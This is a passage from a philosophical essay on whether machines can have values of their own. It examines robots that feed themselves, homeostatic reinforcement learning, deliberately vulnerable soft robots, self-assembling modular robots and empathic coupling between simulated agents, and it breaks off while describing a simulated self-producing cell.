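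Motivation should then show up as unpredictability in the body. As support, Froese cites findings that neural activity has lower entropy (is more predictable) in dreamless sleep than in waking life, and higher entropy under psychedelic drugs. These findings fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit a brain that simply has more going on when awake. The theory must also explain why behaviour that physical causes don't fully determine isn't merely random. Froese answers that the body amplifies tiny undetermined events and responds to them in ways that suit the situation. A successor paper, *Irruption and Absorption*, adds that action should introduce differences into material processes and perception should remove them, with measurable effects on how variable those processes are. This makes the theory easier to test in animals, but it doesn't show how to give an artificial agent motivations.

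By 2026 the argument had broadened from these particular equations to formal description in general. If Rubin and colleagues are right in their August 2026 paper that no algorithmic description can fully capture organizational closure, then no formula for empowerment or free energy can either. Kiverstein and colleagues had already conceded part of this, accepting that the simulated bacterium may be a model of autonomy without having any, since it exists only in a computer and exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings. But a machine that uses a formula is not bound by the limits on what the formula can capture. A robot that chose its actions by expected free energy, and stopped working unless they kept it supplied with energy, would have a need that the simulated bacterium lacks.

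## Robots that must keep up their energy or bodily state

Unlike the simulated bacterium, a physical robot has a battery that runs down. Some engineers have built robots that draw power from food or take in new parts. Other researchers have modelled bodily needs in simulated agents or proposed making robots fragile on purpose. This work raises the question of whether a machine has something to care about because it can run out of energy or break.

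### A robot that runs on dead flies

EcoBot-II, built in Bristol in 2004, gets its electricity from microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest organic matter and release electrons that an electrode collects. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues took the bacteria from sewage sludge and used oxygen from the air to complete the reaction at the other electrode. When they fed the robot dead flies, it could drive towards light, measure the temperature and transmit its readings by radio. They called this a partial form of energetic autonomy.

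In *Energetically autonomous robots* (2006), Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues tested sugar, fruit and dead flies as fuels and compared the electricity each yielded with its total energy content. In endurance tests, their robot ran for 12 days. According to Froese and Ziemke, Melhuish and colleagues set two long-term conditions for an energetically autonomous robot. It must recharge only through interaction with its environment, and its tasks must require more energy in total than it had at the start.

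EcoBot-II needed food to act, but people supplied it. The robot moved towards light, which neither brought it food nor helped its bacteria. *EcoBot-III*, by Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, describes a successor with an artificial digestive system, designed to collect food and water from its surroundings. This robot could operate for seven days in an enclosed arena, using 48 small fuel cells and expelling its waste.

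Froese and Ziemke ask what would follow if EcoBot-II could gather enough food to support its own foraging. They compare it with an ordinary robot that recharges at a wall socket and, when its battery is flat, stops until someone recharges it. EcoBot-II is slightly more precarious because it depends on living microbes. But they conclude that its need to maintain its energy is still imposed from outside, whereas an organism's need arises from its self-production. They therefore agree with its makers, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, that EcoBot-II is a symbiosis between microbes and a robot. The makers call this symbiosis "primitive" in *EcoBot-II*.

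A cow also relies on microbes to digest its food, so EcoBot-II's reliance on bacteria does not by itself show that the robot lacks a metabolism of its own. But the cow builds its tissues, including the gut that houses the microbes, from what they release. In EcoBot-II, the flies feed the bacteria and power the motors, but none of this material replaces a worn gear or a corroded wire, so the only metabolism in the robot is that of the bacteria.

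### The loop of foraging and energy

Froese and Ziemke then suggest looking for autonomy in the loop that runs through the robot and its environment, rather than in the robot. In a robot that truly fed itself, foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power the foraging, as long as the robot found food often enough. The self-sustaining unit would then be the whole loop.

If an engineer replaced the fuel cells with a power cable, the robot would keep working without flies, but the loop of foraging and digestion would be gone. The need for flies therefore belongs to the loop and not to the robot, much as the need for repetition belongs to a habit. The loop has an advantage over the simulated habits, however, because its fragility comes from bacteria that starve without food rather than from a term in a program.

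It is less clear whether the loop is operationally closed, because the loop depends on wheels, wiring and a controller that neither foraging nor digestion maintains. Froese and Ziemke suggest letting the state of the microbes and the robot's controller affect each other. Starving microbes could then change how the robot searches for food, which would bring the loop closer to adaptivity.

Froese and Ziemke also admit that nobody yet knows how to identify an autonomous system of this kind. A loop of behaviour has no visible boundary like a cell's membrane, and it isn't even clear what should count as a process once a model leaves out the physical flow of energy. They therefore describe something that could have needs of its own, but don't show that EcoBot-II or any later robot contains it.

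### Reward as the reduction of a need

EcoBot-II has a physical need but cannot learn how to meet it. With reinforcement learning, an agent can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer normally decides in advance what earns a reward, but Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate it from the state of the agent's body. They developed the theory to explain how animals behave, not to give machines values.

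They start with a list of bodily variables, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point at which it would ideally stay. The drive is the distance of the body's present state H from these set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h is the present level of one variable, h* is its set point, and the sum is over all the variables. The parameters n and m determine how quickly the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. If an outcome such as a meal changes the body's state by K, its reward is the resulting reduction in drive:

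r = D(H) − D(H + K)

For one variable, setting n to 4 and m to 2 makes the drive the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 100 and the agent eats ten units of food, each of which raises its level by one:

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

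The same food is worth seven times as much to the agent at level 60 as at level 90, and it becomes a punishment once the agent has had enough. If the drive were simply the distance from the setpoint, ten units of food would be worth 10 at both levels. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1, so that a hungrier animal finds food more rewarding.

They also prove that an agent that seeks these rewards will keep its body stable, provided it discounts the future. Suppose a reward loses value by a factor γ, below 1, for each step of delay. If time passes in steps, the rewards then add up to

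D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The agent cannot change D₀, so the only way to collect more reward is to lower its later drives, especially the early ones.

Without discounting, the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent that goes straight from 60 to 100 collects 1,600. An agent that first falls to 10 loses 6,500, then gains 8,100 as it recovers to 100, so it also ends with 1,600. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the total doesn't depend on the route, even when the route threatens survival. They conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay stable.

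The theory also explains how an animal can act before its body departs from the set point. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The animals' temperature fell significantly on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, they received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, apparently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

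Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with simulated agents that could respond to the cue by raising their temperature or do nothing. The agents gradually learned to warm up, because doing so kept them closer to their set point after the ethanol and so earned them more reward. The theory predicts that animals can also learn deliberate actions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) notes that researchers have also used the theory to model risk aversion.

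This is a good model of adaptivity, since the agent learns to counteract a harmful change before it happens. But the set point, like the simulated bacterium's preference, is only a number in the program. If the designer changed it from 100 to 20, eating ten units of food at level 60 would give a reward of −900, and the agent would learn to avoid food until its level fell to 20. The formula would work the same way if the designer added another agent's needs to the list of variables.

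An animal can be wrong about its needs in a way that this agent can't. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses a food's taste and feel in the mouth to estimate how much it will reduce drive, and that errors in this estimate may explain why people overeat very palatable food. The estimate is wrong because the food's actual effect on the body is different. A designer could simulate this error by giving the agent separate numbers for the estimated and actual effects of food, but the designer would have chosen both numbers.

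### Machines designed to be vulnerable

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, want the condition of a machine's body to matter to the machine. They observe that many researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They propose that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as an overarching goal. Organisms preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps the body within limits compatible with life. They say that in creatures with minds, feelings express the state of the body and help guide behaviour.

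Man and Damasio would begin by "introducing vulnerability", a phrase Nerdist quotes from their article. They would build robots from soft materials, whereas engineers usually protect a robot with a hard shell. The research they draw on includes electronic skin that locates damage and circuits that repair themselves. A soft body can register many degrees of pressure and injury, and a machine could learn to relate these signals to what it sees and hears. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes the aim as a robot that can sense danger to its own existence.

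Man and Damasio claim that such machines would have equivalents of feelings, work better in varied environments, and help researchers study consciousness. These claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether a robot with a sensitive skin copes better with rough ground, but a good result would not show that the robot felt anything. In their conclusion, Man and Damasio write more cautiously that robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling".

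Vulnerability alone does not give a thing values. A wine glass breaks easily, but it does nothing to keep itself whole. A robot that protects its skin might still have little at stake if its controller sat in a steel box, because the controller would go on registering damage however badly the skin was torn. The robot's own activity would depend on its success only if damage to the skin eventually impaired whatever protects it.

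Man and Damasio's question also applies to their own proposal. If a designer writes self-preservation into the robot as a goal, the goal is still the designer's, even though it refers to the robot. Their emphasis on the body suggests a better answer, which is to build a machine that cannot keep operating unless it maintains itself.

The follow-up study *Need is All You Need* (2022) applies the idea to artificial neural networks instead of soft robots. It concerns "concept shift", when the correct answers for the same inputs change over time. A network that adapts to such changes may be more useful, but it can adapt well without a body that it could lose.

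### Robots that grow by taking in parts

In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) address a different limitation of ordinary robots, whose bodies can't grow or replace damaged parts. They set two criteria for a robot metabolism. A robot must grow without active physical help from anything except robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy, robots and robot parts.

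The robots are built from Truss Links, motorized bars that each weigh 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end can attach to other links from many angles. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards, but links joined together can steer and climb.

Wyder and colleagues placed six links on a sloping course 3.9 metres long. Three links formed a triangle, the other three formed a star, and the two shapes joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

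With this extra link, the robot moved more than 66.5% faster down a ten-degree slope. Its steps were shorter, about 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27, but each took 16 seconds instead of 36. Its speed also varied much more because it tended to turn away from the direction of the slope.

The robots could also recover from some kinds of damage. When they fell off a 30-centimetre ledge and broke apart, the links sometimes crawled back together, but several attempts failed. In another test, a tetrahedron dropped its walking stick and replaced it with a link it found. Links are programmed to contract and detach when their batteries run low, which Wyder and colleagues compare to programmed cell death.

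In all the physical experiments, however, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, sending commands or starting prepared movement sequences. The robot therefore didn't decide that it needed a part, look for one or judge whether it fitted. Forming the tetrahedron was difficult even with a person in control. The operator learned to do it over 37 attempts, during which the group also adjusted the course, and first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

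To find out what the links might form by chance, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random commands. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of them, partly because the links started in favourable positions. No tetrahedron formed, though they expect that one would have with more time and more runs. A finished robot can make it easier for others to assemble. In a further experiment, one robot reached down through a slot and lifted a flat arrangement of links so that it could close into a tetrahedron. This worked in three of the last ten attempts.

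The robots also do not make their own components. People build each link from off-the-shelf motors, a circuit board, batteries and printed plastic, with materials costing over $200. Each link is already a complete working machine when a robot picks it up, whereas a cell makes its enzymes and much of its membrane from simpler molecules.

A system can take in ready-made parts and still produce itself. Wyder and colleagues compare their robot's links to the roughly 20 amino acids from which living things build proteins. Humans can't make nine of these and have to get them from food, but the human body assembles amino acids into proteins, and some of those proteins carry out the assembly. In the robot, joining links produces a new shape but doesn't produce or renew the motors that did the joining.

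In the recovery experiments, the links can crawl back together after a fall because each still works when separated from the others. A link needs its battery but doesn't need to be attached to the robot. A cell's metabolism, by contrast, soon fails after its membrane bursts. The links' independence makes the robot easier to repair, but it also means that the robot as a whole doesn't maintain them.

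### Where a limit comes from and what depends on it

Critics can object that designers chose the limits these machines have to stay within, and that a machine that goes outside them can usually be restarted.

One reply to the objection about designers is that organisms didn't choose their limits either. Natural selection shaped the mechanism that keeps a mammal's body at about 37°C, and each animal inherits it. Froese and Ziemke count a robot's limit as external whether a designer specifies it directly or an evolutionary algorithm produces it. They therefore need to explain why an evolved limit is external to a robot but an animal's own.

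Their explanation is that natural selection works on individuals that already maintain and reproduce themselves. In an evolutionary algorithm, a designer has to specify the individuals and usually the fitness function. Nature has no such function, because an animal's descendants depend on whether it survives and reproduces. This difference doesn't guarantee that an evolved set point is good for the animal. Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upriver and die soon after they spawn. Selection favoured this because salmon that do it leave more offspring.

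We can't learn from a limit's history what happens now if the system exceeds it, but we can investigate that without deciding whether purposes are real. According to Froese and Ziemke, mainstream biology treats the purposes of both organisms and feedback machines as a convenient shorthand, which biologists replace with an explanation from evolutionary history. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a limit is really the system's own.

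Some people with diabetes wear a pump that adjusts their insulin to keep their blood sugar near a target. Someone else may have chosen the target, but the need it serves is the body's own, since the patient can die if their blood sugar goes too far outside a safe range. We judge the target by that need. If the target is set dangerously low, the pump can meet it perfectly and still harm the patient. The simulated agent has a target of 100 but no need by which anyone could judge it.

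The reply about evolution therefore refutes the claim that a designed limit can never be a machine's own. But it doesn't show that any of these machines has a need, because that depends on what fails when the limit is exceeded. The light-seeking robot's homeostatic neurons, for example, keep working outside their range.

The restart objection is more relevant, but some living things can restart too. Tardigrades, microscopic animals that often live in moss, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism and revive when water returns. Doctors can sometimes restart a heart. The more important difference is how an unmet need affects the system that was supposed to meet it. If an animal's blood sugar falls far enough, the brain that directs its search for food starts to fail, and then the animal dies. A flat battery stops a robot's controller but leaves it intact.

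A designer could make restarting impossible by fitting the robot with an explosive that destroyed its controller when the battery ran out. The robot would then have something to lose, and its behaviour would determine whether it survived. But nothing it did would renew its parts, and an engineer could end the danger by removing the explosive. An animal's need for food cannot be removed in this way, because its body constantly breaks down and has to be rebuilt. Having something to lose is therefore not enough for value in Di Paolo and colleagues' sense, which also requires a self-sustaining process.

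A more promising machine would combine EcoBot's foraging with the replacement of parts. It would use the energy it gathered to find working links and replace worn ones, including those that carried its controller. If it went too long without finding energy or working links, it would lose the ability to forage and repair itself. It would therefore need energy and parts because of how it kept itself going, even though people had designed the links. It would not be autopoietic, because it would still depend on a factory to make the links. It might still have values by Di Paolo and colleagues' definition, but whether it cared about anything in Jonas's sense would be at least as uncertain as it is for a bacterium.

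## Values that arise in interaction between agents

The foraging loop that Froese and Ziemke described runs through a robot and its surroundings, which could include another agent. Two people who talk, dance or quarrel also form a loop, since each affects what the other does next. Some enactive theorists claim that such an interaction can sustain itself and have norms that neither participant brought to it. If they are right, two machines might have something at stake together even if neither does alone.

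### Two people in a corridor

Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but they step to the same side, then both switch sides at the same moment and block each other again. Both are trying to end the deadlock, but it continues because each correction matches the other's. It may stop only when one stands still and lets the other choose.

Di Paolo and colleagues use the corridor example to show how interaction can produce coordination. Two people in the street might turn their heads together because someone behind them screamed, or because both, for some neurological reason, turn their heads every hour on the hour. Neither person's movement depends on the other's in these cases. The movements in the corridor do depend on each other, so we could not explain their pattern by studying either person alone.

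Coordination can also keep an interaction going. When a wolf walks past another that is sitting down, the sitting wolf sometimes gets up, and the two circle head to tail. The circling gives them time to assess each other before they fight or part.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, argue that an interaction can take on a form of autonomy. They define a social interaction as a coupling that two or more autonomous agents regulate, and that itself becomes autonomous while the agents keep their autonomy. One person dragging another down a corridor would not qualify, because the person being dragged would not keep their autonomy.

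The term "participatory sense-making" extends sense-making to interactions between agents. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* describes it as a process in which both the individuals and their interaction generate and transform meaning. It comes in degrees, from one person merely drawing another's attention to something, to two academics working together so closely that they arrive at an interpretation neither had before and nobody can attribute to just one of them. Di Paolo and colleagues think much depends on timing, which might help explain why the same person is shy with one acquaintance and flamboyant with another.

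When two people trying to pass in a corridor keep stepping into each other's way, their interaction persists against the wishes of both. It is less convincing as an example of a norm. The pattern continues only while both people keep moving at the same time, and nothing acts to keep them doing so. When one person stops, it ends. A conversation is a better candidate, because people often repair one that falters by repeating a question or changing the subject. But they usually do this because they want something from the conversation or from each other, so it is hard to tell whether the repair serves a norm of the interaction or the aims they already had.

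### Recognizing another person by touch

*Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009) describes an experiment in which two blindfolded people had to recognize each other with almost none of the usual cues. Each person moved a cursor left or right along a virtual line whose ends joined to form a loop. They felt a touch whenever their cursor crossed something, and the touch was either on or off.

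Each participant could meet three things on the line: the other person's cursor, a fixed object of the same size, and a decoy that followed the other person's cursor at a constant distance. The other person could not feel anything through the decoy. Participants therefore could not tell the three apart from a single touch.

People nevertheless managed to recognize each other, and Di Paolo and colleagues explain how. Someone who feels a touch tends to turn back and move to and fro across whatever caused it. If it was the other person's decoy, the other person felt nothing and keeps searching, which moves the decoy away. Someone can mistake the decoy for the other person for a while if the other person happens to be moving to and fro elsewhere, but this soon ends. When the two cursors meet, both people feel a touch and turn back, so they meet again, which makes this the only stable situation.

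The pair can therefore succeed even if neither person can tell a cursor from a decoy by its feel, because one person's search removes the wrong answer for the other. This is good evidence that an ability can depend on an interaction as well as on the individuals in it, but it doesn't show that the interaction sets a standard of success. The experimenters set that standard when they decided that finding the person was right and finding the decoy was wrong. If they had asked people to find the decoy, the cursors would probably still have tended to stay together, and this would have counted as failure.

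### Simulated partners

Di Paolo, Rohde and Hiroyuki Iizuka then evolved simulated agents, controlled by small neural networks, for the same task. Like people, the agents stayed in contact by repeatedly turning back. But they moved across a fixed object in almost the same way as across a partner. People do not confuse the two, perhaps because they can discount the changes in touch that their own movements cause.

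The agent seemed to distinguish its partner from a fixed object by how long each touch lasted. If two cursors of the same size move in opposite directions at the same speed, they pass each other in half the time that one of them would take to pass a fixed object. The partner therefore seems smaller than the object, although it is not. This difference appears only while the two agents coordinate, each moving left as the other moves right. Because the agents respond to the apparently smaller size by continuing to coordinate, their coordination produces the cue that sustains it.

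If this explanation is right, changing the size of the fixed object should lead the agent to the wrong answer. Di Paolo and colleagues found that it easily did. Testing people with the same change would show whether they ever rely on the length of a touch. People seem to handle fixed objects differently, so the model is better evidence for what interaction can do than for what people did in the experiment.

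An earlier model by Di Paolo is a more useful test. Two round, wheeled robots had to find each other and stay close. Each had a loudspeaker and two microphones, which also picked up the robot's own sound, and no other sensors. A robot that made sound continuously would drown out its partner, but if it stayed silent, its partner would have nothing to follow.

The successful robots solved this by rotating. A robot's body blocks some of the sound from outside, so when the robot turns, it hears its partner's sound rise and fall while its own stays the same. This rhythm affected when each robot made a sound, and eventually they took turns. Once they were close, they also moved in alternation, in a dance-like pattern. Their coordination sometimes broke down and then recovered.

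When Di Paolo replaced one robot with a recording of a partner from an earlier interaction, the other robot could not produce any of these behaviours. The recorded sounds came from a successful exchange, but they did not change in response to what the robot did. So each robot's part in the pattern depended on the other's continuing response. This mutual dependence is closer to operational closure than what happened in the node-based robots, where habits only competed for a robot's time.

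However, failing to find each other would not have harmed the robots. They stayed together because the fitness function had favoured robots that did. As with the light-seeking robots, a person set the standard, but here no robot could meet it alone.

### Autonomy between machines

Froese and Ziemke conjecture that constitutive autonomy could emerge in the interaction between several machines that lack it individually. The machines would then be to the interaction roughly what molecules are to a cell.

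As with the foraging loop, Froese and Ziemke admit that nobody yet knows how to tell whether this has happened, whereas biologists have at least rough guidelines for detecting autopoiesis among molecules. They also accept that a system can look autonomous at one level of description and not at another. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, because anyone who fails to find autonomy may have described the system at the wrong level.

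Di Paolo's recordings suggest a partial test. One could treat each robot's rhythm of sounds and movements as a process, interrupt one process, and see whether the other stops. But two pendulums on a shared beam would pass a version of this test, because holding one still prevents the other from staying in step with it. A researcher would also have to show that the agents regulate their coupling, for example by changing what they do when coordination starts to fail. The sound-making robots' recovery from breakdowns is encouraging, but further experiments would have to determine whether they detect a breakdown and respond to it, or behave as they always do until they happen to fall back into step.

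Even a positive result would leave the same gap as in the theory of habits, because the interactions between these robots do not make or repair any robot.

### Play and the making of rules

The norms considered so far follow from what a pattern needs to continue. In play, people also make and change norms. This interests Di Paolo and colleagues because of a puzzle the developmental psychologist Margaret Donaldson raised. People constantly invent goals, such as breaking a record, and pursue them passionately. An account of human intelligence should therefore explain why people came to value mathematics, as well as how they do it.

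Their answer, which they present as speculative, begins with the fact that animals play only when they have energy and safety to spare, not in response to an urgent need. Much of this play is social. A young baboon may let a smaller infant chase it. Animals can also explore the excitement of aggression safely if they have signals that distinguish a mock fight from a real one. Participants in a chase create a situation that has a meaning for them, while knowing that it isn't what it appears to be.

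Pretending takes this further. Jean Piaget described a 15-month-old who laid her head on a blanket as if it were a pillow, and smiled. He thought she was applying a familiar pattern of action to a new object. Donaldson objected that if this were all, the blanket would be just another pillow, and she would have no reason to smile. She must also notice the difference and feel that she is getting away with something.

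Lev Vygotsky, another developmental psychologist, thought that children turn to play when they cannot satisfy a desire immediately, and that through play they learn to detach meanings from things. At first the child relies on resemblance, as when a doll looks like a person. Later she relies mostly on her own gestures. If she makes a stick move and sound like a horse, she accepts it as a horse and then has to ride it properly, so a meaning she created now constrains how she acts.

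Rules can also arise in interaction. Di Paolo and colleagues describe a child who has bounced a ball nine times and is unhappy because she cannot do better. Nobody gave her this target, and her survival does not depend on it, but it is as serious for her as a biological norm. She makes the rules and also follows them, and they call the playful body "a new form of autonomous being." The game becomes random if its rules are too loose and boring once she has exhausted its possibilities, so a good player changes the rules to keep it fun.

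The child's ball game comes closest to self-determination of all the examples in this section. She can revise her norms when they stop working, rather than merely following norms that result from her organization. The ball, her skill and her growing boredom all affect which rule she adopts next, whereas in Di Paolo and Iizuka's agent with a self-instruction component, one part gives orders and the rest carries them out. She also learns what she wants from the game by playing it.

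A designer could easily write a program that invents a rule, follows it and replaces it after nine successes, but the designer would have decided when the rules change, and failing to follow one would not matter to the program. Di Paolo and colleagues explain play through pleasure, frustration and laughter, and offer no artificial model of it. They also make play depend on a temporary freedom from pressing needs, and a robot that has no needs cannot be temporarily freed from them. Their account therefore explains how a living creature could acquire values unrelated to survival, but gives little reason to think that a machine could start with such values.

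### Agents that share a need

The opposite approach is to start with agents that have bodily needs, then make each agent's needs depend on the others'. Yoshida and Man (2024) did this in simulation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, with agents that earn rewards by reducing a bodily need. They based their first environment on experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which a capuchin monkey with access to food shared it through a mesh with another that had none.

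One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other. The Partner can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step and stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. In one, the Possessor's drive depended only on its own energy. In another, it could also observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. In the third, affective empathy, it could not observe the Partner, but the Partner's drive contributed to its own:

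D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth condition combined observation with this coupling. An agent's own drive is the negative natural logarithm of how desirable its state is, with a desirability of 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. This gives the Possessor the following drives:

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Drive without coupling | Drive with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
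| High | High | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| High | Low | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Low | High | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Low | Low | 3.00 | 4.49 |

Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor eats, its energy stays high and the Partner's stays low. If it passes the food, the Partner recovers, but the Possessor's energy has a one-in-ten chance of becoming low. Without coupling, the Possessor's expected drive at the next step is 0.05 if it eats and 0.35 if it passes, so it should never pass. With coupling, its expected drive is 1.55 if it eats and 0.37 if it passes, so it should pass. Looking one step ahead, passing is better whenever the weight on the Partner's drive is above 0.1.

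The simulation results were consistent with this analysis. Across 20 training runs in each condition, a Possessor without coupling rarely passed food, even when it could observe that the Partner was hungry, and the runs stayed short. With coupling, both agents survived for long periods in runs capped at 2,000 steps. A coupled Possessor that could not observe the Partner passed food very often, apparently more than the Partner needed. One that could observe the Partner tended to wait until the Partner's energy was low.

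The same difference appeared when the agents could move. In one environment, the Possessor had to collect food at one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a Partner trapped at the other. In another, both agents moved freely across a two-dimensional field, but an agent could not move if its energy fell below −0.7. At each step, an agent also had a 0.0005 chance of an accident that put it in this condition. It then had roughly 300 steps left unless its partner brought food, because it lost 0.001 energy per step and the limit was −1. Only coupled agents learned to bring food to their partners.

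In these simulations the Possessor could observe a need directly. In a follow-up, Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The rule that produced the expression was the same for both agents. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner. In the row of five positions, the average number of steps both agents survived was:

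| Condition | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observation and coupling | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The ranges cover two versions, in which the Possessor observed either the raw expression or its own estimate of the Partner's energy. In this environment, a Partner that starts at the set point of zero and never eats reaches the limit in about 333 steps, so the agents that only observed seem to have barely helped it. The results for coupled agents varied widely. Yoshida and Man had not expected coupling to help an untrained agent and cannot yet fully explain why it did.

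These experiments separate knowing about a need from having a reason to meet it, two things we could easily confuse if we only watched the agents. But Yoshida and Man wrote the concern for the Partner into the Possessor's drive and chose its weight, so it did not arise from the agents' interaction. The agents did learn how to help.

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, who included Man and Damasio, argued in *Preventing antisocial robots* that vulnerability could support artificial empathy. This extends Man and Damasio's proposal for fragile machines to how such machines would treat others. Yoshida and Man's results show that vulnerability alone is not enough, because the uncoupled agents learned to meet their own needs but let their partners starve.

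An agent in these simulations also would not need to be vulnerable to help, since a designer could give it a drive that depended only on its partner's energy. Having its own body is more useful for understanding the partner than for motivating help. The Possessor in the follow-up could interpret the Partner's expressions only because it had experienced how its own expressions varied with its energy. This supports part of the argument for artificial empathy, as long as the two bodies are alike. A robot that expressed low energy with a flashing light would learn little from its own experience about a hungry child.

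### Groups, and people with their tools

Some philosophers look for non-living agents in systems that include people. Tomczyk considers a person who uses a device such as a smartphone to solve a problem, where each one's next step depends on what the other has just done. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a person and a device connected in this way can form a single cognitive system. Tomczyk argues that this system can also meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for being an autonomous agent: it forms a distinct individual, is the source of its own activity, and pursues something of value that the person could not have achieved alone. Since the system as a whole is not alive, Tomczyk concludes that an agent does not have to be alive.

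Whether a system of interacting agents has values of its own depends largely on who decides where the system begins and ends. Barandiaran and colleagues do not count a newborn kitten as the agent of its movement when its mother pulls it closer to keep it warm. Fred Cummins replied that if we treat the cat family as one system, the movement comes from inside it. Tomczyk accepts that observers can draw boundaries differently for different purposes. But the individuality condition was meant to exclude systems that only an observer groups together. A person and their phone are such a grouping, because the person's body still maintains its own boundary when they put the phone down, and the phone does nothing to hold the larger system together.

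Groups have a better claim to be autopoietic, because their members can keep them in existence by making and enforcing rules and recruiting new members. John Mingers objects that an autopoietic system produces its own components, whereas a club does not produce its members. People can also leave a club or belong to several at once, which makes its boundary hard to draw. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this difficulty by treating acts of communication, rather than people, as the components of a social system. One communication leads to another, and the system determines what counts as relevant. Mingers replies that Luhmann does not explain how these communications arise from the people who take part.

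Tomczyk also discusses the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue. People in a queue behave in ways they would not if they were standing around at random, and no single member can make them do so. Elder-Vass is right that the arrangement affects its members. But Tomczyk's claim that the queue produces its norm is doubtful, because most people already know how to queue when they join one. The queue does produce a modest standard that no member brought to it, since its particular order makes it wrong for this person to go before that one.

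None of these cases shows that a system could be an agent without any living parts. Tomczyk acknowledges that both sorts of system meet the conditions because of their living components, and she sets aside the question of wholly artificial agents. She still concludes that autonomous agency could emerge from processes other than those of life, such as linguistic communication. Her argument does not support a conclusion this strong, because agency could require living parts even if it does not require the whole system to be alive.

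### Stakes of their own

A sceptic can accept everything the experiments show about coordination and still deny that it amounts to value for anyone. As with the smoker's habit, any values would belong to the pattern and not to the people who carry it out. If a couple's quarrels follow the same course every week, an apology at the right moment would be bad for the quarrel and good for both partners. But we would explain why the quarrel matters by describing what it does to the couple.

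This is partly because people feel their connections with one another. *Emotion and ethics*, which Steve Torrance co-wrote, distinguishes various ways in which people are, and feel, emotionally connected in their encounters. Two robots that take turns making sounds are connected in that each affects the other, but nothing in the model gives us reason to think that either robot feels the connection.

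The sceptic can add that the human examples have stakes only because the participants are alive. We can test this by imagining machines in their place. Two delivery robots with the same rule for avoiding collisions could block each other in a corridor just as people do. Programs could keep a queue in order, and a community of language-model agents might develop its own conventions. Much of the organization would remain, so it does not depend on the participants being alive. But nobody would be late, embarrassed or cheated of their turn. The sceptic is therefore right about these examples, but it does not follow that interactions between machines can never have stakes.

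Machines could have a stake in an interaction if they needed each other to keep working. Yoshida and Man simulate this in a two-dimensional field, where an agent that has an accident will starve unless the other feeds it, whether or not their drives are coupled. In Barandiaran and Egbert's terms, the agents' situation establishes a norm of helping, but only the coupled agents follow it. The uncoupled agents fail to meet this norm, which is not part of their rewards. The norm still comes from the program, because the designers decided what an accident does and when an agent starves.

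Physical robots could depend on each other without such rules. Wyder and colleagues' modular robots can already help one another assemble, though a person has to control them. Suppose two such robots could each replace the other's worn links but not their own. Each would eventually break down without the other's help. Apart from its supply of energy and new links, the pair would be a self-maintaining system, though neither robot would be one alone. Each robot's need for the other would result from how the pair maintained itself, and deleting a term from a reward function would not remove that need.

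## Simulated cells and whether self-production is enough

Nobody has built the pair of robots that repair each other, but researchers have simulated systems that make their own parts since the 1970s. In *Autopoiesis* (1974), Varela, Maturana and Uribe described a computer program in which a ring of particles repairs itself. If self-production were enough for having values, this simulated ring would be a better candidate for having them than any battery-powered robot.

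### A cell on a grid

The cell exists on a rectangular grid. Most positions hold a substrate element, and one or more hold a catalyst. A third kind of element, the link, appears only once the program is running. Three interactions produce the cell:

1. When two substrate elements lie side by side next to a catalyst, they can combine into one link. Each catalyst makes at most one link per time step.
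2. Links can bond to one another in unbranched chains, and a chain can close on itself.
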